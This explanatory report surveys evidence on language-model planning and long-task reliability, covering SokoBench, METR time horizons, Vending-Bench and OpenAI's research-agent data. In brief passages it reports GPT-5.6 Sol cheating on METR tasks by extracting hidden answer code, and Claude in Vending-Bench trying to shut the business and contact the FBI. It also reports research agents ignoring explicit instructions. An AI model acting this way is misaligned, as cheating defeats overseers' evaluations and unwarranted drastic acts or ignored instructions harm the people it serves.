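Language models look much worse at planning in two tests from 2026. The first, *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with one box. The player starts at one end and the goal is at the other, so the solution is to keep walking in the same direction. *SokoBench* tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B on corridors of five to 100 squares. Accuracy fell sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves, and all three models failed almost completely on the longest corridors.

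A corridor requires no decisions, and Monti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to miscounting. The model receives the map as rows of typed characters, with a # for each piece of wall, and must count the squares between the player and the goal. A small chance of losing count at each square becomes a large chance over a long corridor. In some runs, the model also repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Unlike the models in the Apple study, these models kept writing more as the problems grew.

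Giving GPT-5-mini a conventional planner helped only modestly. The model had to describe the corridor to the planner and often gave the wrong length, so the planner returned a solution that was correct only for a corridor of that length.

The tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used avoid this difficulty because the formal description names every location and states which ones are connected, so a model doesn't have to count characters to find the walls. The models and test conditions also differed. Monti and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort with a fixed limit on its output. Their result is good evidence about how well these models read and follow a typed map, but weak evidence about how well they choose between actions.

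*Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, tests models with pictures. Of its 699 questions about physical scenes, 230 ask for a plan, such as a route through a building or an order for moving objects when a container holds only a few. The others test whether a model understands space and time, for example by asking it to distinguish an object from its reflection. Qwen3.8-Max did best of the 28 models, answering 75.0% of all the questions and 81.7% of the planning questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten the conventional planners, answered only 43.9% of the planning questions correctly.

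A model that misreads an image will plan for the wrong scene. Feng and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B about the positions of objects. It answered 90.9% of questions correctly with one clear photograph, but 68.2% when they added four taken from misleading angles. Poor perception probably also explains part of Gemini's low planning score, but not necessarily all. Letting models reason before answering raised planning scores by an average of 31.1 percentage points, about twice the gain on the spatial questions, so the planning questions seem to require more than perception.

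The scores from these tests can't be compared directly, because the models, tasks and formats all differ. A better comparison would be to give one model the same Sokoban puzzles as pictures, text maps and formal descriptions. If it solved far more of the formal versions, its failures on the others would mostly come from misreading the layout.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A valid plan doesn't show how the model found it. Gemini's written reasoning offers some clues, but *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) warns that a model's explanation may not reflect the computation behind its answer. A model might also plan without writing the plan down, by representing a later word or action inside the network before it produces the words leading up to it.

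In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found an example of planning in how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". A model could in principle write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and look for a suitable word only at the end, which is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues had expected.

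To find out, they built a more interpretable approximation of the network, whose features tend to respond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The "rabbit" feature also influenced words in the middle of the second line, including the "like" that set up a comparison with a rabbit.

The researchers altered these features in the original model to test whether it was using them, since activity alone wouldn't show that. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they also inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". They inserted words in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word about 70% of the time. The change affected the whole line, which suggests that the model had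 been choosing its earlier words to reach the word at the end.

Producing one token at a time doesn't prevent a model from taking later tokens into account, and next-token training can plausibly teach it to do so. Poets often have a rhyme in mind when they begin a line, and the rhyme affects which words they put before it. A model that anticipates the rhyme will therefore predict those words better.

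But a line of verse is a very short horizon. The model only had to reach one of several suitable words, and no action along the way could make that impossible, whereas one badly placed box can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable. The experiment didn't show that the model compares long sequences of actions, which AlphaZero does when it searches. It also covered only one fairly small model from 2024, and the researchers say their methods gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

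The experiment also does not explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro solves planning tasks, since Gemini can use thousands of tokens of written reasoning to keep track of the blocks. It wrote much more reasoning on disguised tasks than on ordinary ones and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Much of its planning may therefore take place in the text. Researchers could run a closer equivalent of the rhyme experiment by looking inside a model for a representation of where the blocks will be several moves later, changing it, and checking whether the next move changes to match.

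## Do errors build up over long tasks?

GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift problem shows that a language model can get a very long sequence right at least once. LeCun's argument about compounding errors implies that this should almost never happen. He assumes that each token a model writes has some probability e of being a mistake that spoils the answer for good. The probability that n tokens in a row are all acceptable is then

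(1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to an agent's actions. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 69-step task half the time. If it gets 99.9% of its steps right, it will complete a 693-step task half the time.

The arithmetic is correct, so any disagreement has to be about the assumptions. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that every error is fatal. It also doesn't give a value for e. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would produce a valid plan of 1,729 steps about once in 35 million attempts, so GPT-5's accuracy on that kind of problem must have been much higher.

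### Errors that an agent can repair

Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. Only the remaining ones count, and the probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps would then do as follows:

| Mistakes repaired | Steps that go wrong for good | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
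| None | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten therefore does as well at 99% accuracy as an agent that repairs nothing does at 99.9%.

An agent's surroundings partly determine how many of its mistakes it can repair. A booking agent that searches for the wrong date can search again, but one that buys a non-refundable ticket for that date has lost the money. The agent also has to notice the mistake. A coding agent can spot an error when a test fails, while a travel agent that has misunderstood what the customer wants may not find out until the customer complains.

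There is some evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read the records of 63 agent runs, about half of them failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4. They found that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information themselves.

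The formula also gives a reason to expect rapid progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps in a task that an agent can complete half the time. Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and warn that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of the tasks models can complete is still growing fast.

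### Carrying out a plan without having to make one

Sinha and colleagues also wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. To remove the need for planning, they put the complete method in the prompt, with a dictionary that paired words with numbers and supplied all the knowledge the task required. At each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers, and added them to a running total. Even small models were nearly perfect on a single turn.

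Accuracy still fell as the task went on, though larger models lasted for many more turns than small ones. Part of the decline came from the text getting longer. To test whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Making the models larger did not fix this. A likely reason is that a network trained to continue text has learned that errors tend to occur together.

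So errors aren't independent, and in this respect LeCun's formula is too optimistic. This matters most for agents that can recover from mistakes. If the first mistake makes the task fail, later ones make no difference, but an agent that fixes a mistake and leaves it in the record may become more likely to make another.

Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem and could carry out many more steps in a single turn. The result is therefore less worrying for current agents, nearly all of which use reasoning models. Adding numbers from a list is also much simpler than most work, and nothing in the task changes or responds to what the model does.

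Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested agents on more varied tasks, collecting over 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude in four areas of agent work. The agents did well on short and medium-length tasks but often broke down when a task needed a long series of actions that depended on one another. This dependence makes errors spread. If an agent booking a trip gets the arrival date wrong, the hotel, train and theatre tickets will all be wrong too, whereas a mistake in one of 50 unrelated emails doesn't affect the other 49.

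### Running a vending machine for months

Some failures look more like an agent losing track of its situation than like isolated slips. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests for this by putting language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. These jobs are easy individually but hard to keep doing sensibly for months of simulated time.

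Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original test in February 2025, ending with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. But its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. In one failed run, it assumed an order had arrived on the expected day, but the order hadn't arrived and it couldn't fill the machine. It wrongly concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

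Every model went off course in some runs and seldom recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's memory for text filled up, so a full memory probably wasn't the main cause.

Claude's original error was small, and a shopkeeper whose delivery was late would have waited another day. The error became serious because each later decision treated the previous wrong conclusion as fact, and Claude eventually wrote to the FBI. A per-step error rate doesn't capture this well, because another agent could make just as many small mistakes and still run a profitable business.

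### How METR measures a time horizon

What counts as a "step" is often unclear. One agent may write a program in a single action, while another writes it line by line. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time it takes a person to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. It then runs an AI agent on every task, normally six times, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

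P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1 and a sixteenth of h when β is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, it treats going from one minute to two the same way as going from one hour to two.

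When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

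### The trend, and how well METR knows it

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, re-estimated many of the figures in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results, with a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

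| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

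On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this apparent speed came from the change of tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the January figures are slightly out of date.

The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Lee reports that after the Opus 4.6 result came out, METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy the measurement was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

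Cheating made the measurements harder still. In June, METR (2026) said in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

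METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. Citing The Information, Faisal also reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that needs judgement. The doubling time is about 3.6 months.

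If that rate held for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The rate falls between the two that METR calculated in January, so it is evidence of continued fast growth but not of further acceleration. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working week is harder to interpret because the tasks also changed. The previous change of tasks shifted GPT-5's horizon by more than half, so this one may account for part of the rise.

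### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's first results looked much like compounding errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate is then

P(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that has a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, although it has only one adjustable number instead of two.

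He suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any of them means failing the whole, and that the agents of the time weren't good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded over 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting earlier errors, but the figures also combine people of different ability, which alone could produce the same pattern.

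Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. tdo (2025) posted the 50% and 80% figures for GPT-5 below in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. All three models' figures come from METR's older set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
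| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

The prediction from Ord's model was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far off for Opus 4.5, which did worse than predicted on short tasks and better on long ones.

The method of fitting the curve may explain much of this. METR (2026) found in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54. The ratio would then be 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. METR doesn't say that both apply to this model, but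 the example shows that a ratio of 0.09 is weak evidence.

Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its failure rate stays constant during each task, but averaged over all the tasks, its 80% horizon is about 21 minutes and its 50% horizon about 111 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The difficult tasks lower the success rate even on short work, and the easy ones keep it from falling as fast on long work. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote.

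METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult, six independent runs would all succeed or all fail on at most about 7% of these tasks.

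A different possibility is that an agent really does become less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It might make most of its mistakes early, for instance by misunderstanding the instructions. Ord came round to this view in 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Other researchers had fitted curves of the form

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is smaller. One analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would correspond to a κ of about 0.48.

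Zhao shows that this evidence can't support the conclusion. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant failure rate, the fitted κ was 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling rate. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be constant, falling or even rising.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more evidence. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. This holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The task length at which all four of four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. In an analysis that Zhao cites, the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run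 one.

Repeated runs agree more than a constant failure rate predicts. This could be because an agent's failure rate rises during a task, as it did for the simpler models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Or human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI, in which case the results depend more on the task than on its length. Runs that METR launched together could also have failed for a shared reason, such as a fault in the testing software. Zhao found the same pattern in five leading models after comparing only runs from separate batches, but with the newer set of tasks the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. To settle the question, researchers would need to vary the length of the same task instead of comparing long tasks with different short ones.

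In METR's data, agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but a good part of the drop may come from long tasks being more likely to include something the agent can't do at all. The simple compounding argument therefore seems a weak explanation of the data.

### Is a 50% success rate good enough?

Marcus objects to the 50% threshold because he sees reliability as the main problem with generative AI. In May 2026 some commentators said that Mythos had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that a higher threshold would leave plenty of room for improvement. He was right, since Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos reached about four hours on METR's chart for 80% success, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

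Marcus had criticised the method a year earlier in *The latest AI scaling graph*, an article written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He praised the care that METR had taken over its tasks but called the premise flawed, because the method rates a problem's difficulty by how long a person takes to solve it. Zhao's results partly support this criticism.

METR defends the 50% threshold mainly on the practical ground that it is the easiest level to estimate reliably. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. Kwa and colleagues couldn't confidently measure a 95% horizon for similar reasons.

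METR also argues that the choice of reliability threshold makes little difference to the trend. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, although the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow in much the same way.

This is good evidence that agents are improving, but a company can't use it to decide whether to trust an agent with a particular job today. The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates for a while. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27. The 80% horizon then rose to four hours with Mythos, so the stall was brief or partly an effect of the curve-fitting.

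At the present rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about seven months if it is now four times shorter, and in about a year if it is 11 times shorter, as it was for Opus 4.5. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon and would take 22 months to reach today's 50% level. But nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and Ord's model failed to predict the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5.

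The usefulness of an agent with a 50% success rate depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. If it had an even chance on every attempt at every task and a program could check its work, a customer could run it six times and get a correct result 98% of the time. But GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, so repeating them would have raised its success rate only to about two thirds. It got another third right every time, so a customer who could identify those tasks in advance could have relied on it for them.

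## Does success on long test tasks carry over to real work?

A customer deciding whether to rely on an agent also needs to know how closely the job resembles the test tasks. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that, because of these differences and other flaws, the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

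### How test tasks differ from work

METR listed five differences, which are easy to see in the case of an agent that books travel:

| Most of METR's 2025 tasks | Booking a real trip |
| --- | --- |
| A program scores the result | The traveller decides whether the trip was any good |
| No other agents take part | Other customers want the same seats |
| Resources are rarely tight | The budget runs out |
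| A single mistake seldom ruins the task | A non-refundable ticket for the wrong date is money lost |
| Little changes unless the agent acts | The airline cancels a flight |

Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, and that it may be unclear what needs doing. Goals can change halfway through a project, and people may disagree at the end about whether someone did it well.

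METR tried to measure the effect of these differences by rating its tasks on 16 "messiness factors". In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The result was a useful warning about the models of early 2025, when the best had a 50% horizon of about an hour, but it is weak evidence about models released since. Messier tasks may also take longer, so messiness may not explain all of the low scores.

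Witkin also doubts the tasks. A collection called HCAST supplied 97 of the original 170, and about a third of the full collection has public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He also questions the human times, which came from 286 successful attempts, about three per task, mostly by people METR's employees knew professionally. METR paid these people by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. But it also paid bonuses for speed, including one for finishing a task faster than everyone else, so it isn't clear whether the recorded times are too long.

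Errors of this kind affect the trend less than they affect the horizon itself. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be unchanged. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly argues that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead, in under a decade, to agents that can do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which would delay each horizon by 23 months at the original doubling time of seven months, and by a year at the latest estimate of 3.6 months. This reasoning assumes that agents improve as fast at real work as at test tasks. AI companies have begun to publish records that partly test this assumption.

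### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

The most detailed of these records come from two OpenAI reports, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The sequel estimates how often agents finish tasks for OpenAI's researchers without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

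The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The table shows estimates for August to October, two of them from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Work | Finished without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
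| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent classify past tasks as successes or failures, using whatever evidence it could find of the outcome. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, leaving out those whose outcome was unclear. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear tasks probably include a lot of work that has no obvious test of success. The remaining tasks would then be unusually easy to check, as METR's tasks are.

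OpenAI changed its method for the November figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of its work and coding makes up the rest, its overall success rate is about 30%. If researchers learn what the agent is good at and raise monitoring's share to half, the rate becomes 52%.

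The bias could also go the other way. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and harder tasks would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from the change in tasks by giving its October agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

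Agents can also be useful on tasks they can't finish alone. According to the September report, researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, while the November figures count only success without help.

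OpenAI's researchers seem to value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, so this is weak evidence of how much work the agents save. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

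### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some requests were probably ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools failed.

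For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Among the models METR had tested, a rise of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extrapolating from this gives horizons of about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and about six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

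OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. We can treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's type of curve through them:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% figure matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. His claim of slow growth also looks right at 80%. But the 50% horizon grew quickly over seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate. The 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones because each curve is based on only two points, both for tasks far longer than 16 minutes.

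The benchmark and workplace horizons aren't fully comparable, because they may count human time differently. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates are for their own experts, their data will show a much shorter time for the same task. Correcting for the full factor of ten would shrink Naam's gaps from 33 and 41 to about three and four.

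Impossible requests also shorten a workplace horizon, especially at high reliability. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of nearly three. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much.

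Nobody steps in during METR's tests, but in real work a researcher may also step in because helping is quicker than waiting. The task then doesn't count as a success without help, even if the agent would eventually have finished it.

Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured the horizons Naam used for the newest models. METR did measure a four-hour 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. But Mythos is an older model from a different company, so this comparison is also imperfect.

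Naam is probably right that agents are much less reliable on ordinary delegated work than their benchmark horizons suggest. The size of the gap is much less certain, and could be closer to threefold than fortyfold. The workplace data are more useful for a company that wants to predict how agents will do on its staff's usual work. METR's tests are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks.

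An unreliable agent can still speed up research if its failures are easy to detect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at one company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup.

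The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Because the assessment measured progress by benchmark scores, it can't show whether progress on less clearly defined work also sped up.

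### Tasks that need judgement

Choosing which experiment to run can matter more to a research project than running it well. METR tried to measure this kind of judgement in the November update to its tests. Kinniment and colleagues included a task in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

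The second task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used two months earlier to test Claude Opus 5.5. A program can score the task by comparing a model's ratings with people's. But people disagree about philosophical arguments, so a low score could mean that the model reasons badly or that its standards differ from the raters'.

The result for the evaluation designs is more striking, because these models had become very good at passing evaluations. How bad the result is depends on how often the same staff would find a human colleague's first design useful, since most research ideas fail, including those of good researchers.

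*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a whole research project in July 2026. They found two unpublished AI papers and asked the authors to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up. The original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both of the agents' papers.

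The logs showed that the two agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents also had AI programs review their drafts. The programs found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. When the data can't support a conclusion, a researcher might look for better data. The agents had the time and money to do this, so many of their mistakes weren't the irreparable kind that LeCun's formula describes.

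Some other failures had less to do with judgement. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. Developers can probably fix these more easily, since a program can check page and time limits.

This experiment covered only two papers and used models available in July, before GPT-6 Astra. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The detailed logs show where the work went wrong, so they are stronger evidence than the two rejections.

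### The Bun port

Agents have also completed some very long jobs. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, reported that agents rewrote it in the programming language Rust, keeping its behaviour the same, in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

If his report is accurate, an agent's work can stay coherent through a project far longer than most of METR's original tasks, at least with supervision. But a port is unusually well suited to agents. The old program shows what the new one has to do, so the engineer doesn't have to describe every detail. A developer can run both versions on the same input, and an agent can use any difference in the results to find its mistake. In the research experiment, there was no finished paper for the agents to compare their drafts with. Most mistakes in a port are also easy to undo before release.

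This is one project, described by the person who ran it, and people are more likely to report successes of this kind than failures. It shows that long jobs can succeed, but not how often they do. It is also unclear how much of the success depended on the supervising engineer. It would be useful to have agents port several programs of similar size, with a fixed limit on the supervisor's time, and to publish the failures as well as the successes.

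### Why slow feedback is hard to train on

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best when a program can check an answer quickly. If a code test takes ten seconds, one computer can run over 8,000 tests a day. But it may take six months to learn whether a research direction was right, so a system that learned only from completed projects, one at a time, would get two results a year.

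Luck makes this worse, because a project's outcome doesn't always reflect how good the choice was. Suppose one way of choosing projects succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. The expected difference would be twice its standard error only after about 800 projects of each kind. Run one after another on one computer, that many ten-second tests would take less than five hours. Six-month projects would take 800 years, unless an enormous number ran at once.

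Coding agents already need many runs to learn which of their choices mattered, and learning this is harder when a run lasts for months. A research project may succeed because someone chose a good question in January, a colleague fixed the data in March, or a competitor published a useful method in May.

Developers can replace the slow result with a quick opinion from a person or another AI model. The reward then arrives in time, but the agent learns to satisfy the judge, whose opinion may be wrong. OpenAI's mathematics results, released in October 2026, show that errors can remain in work that looks finished. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that also undermined work depending on it, and revised 14 others.

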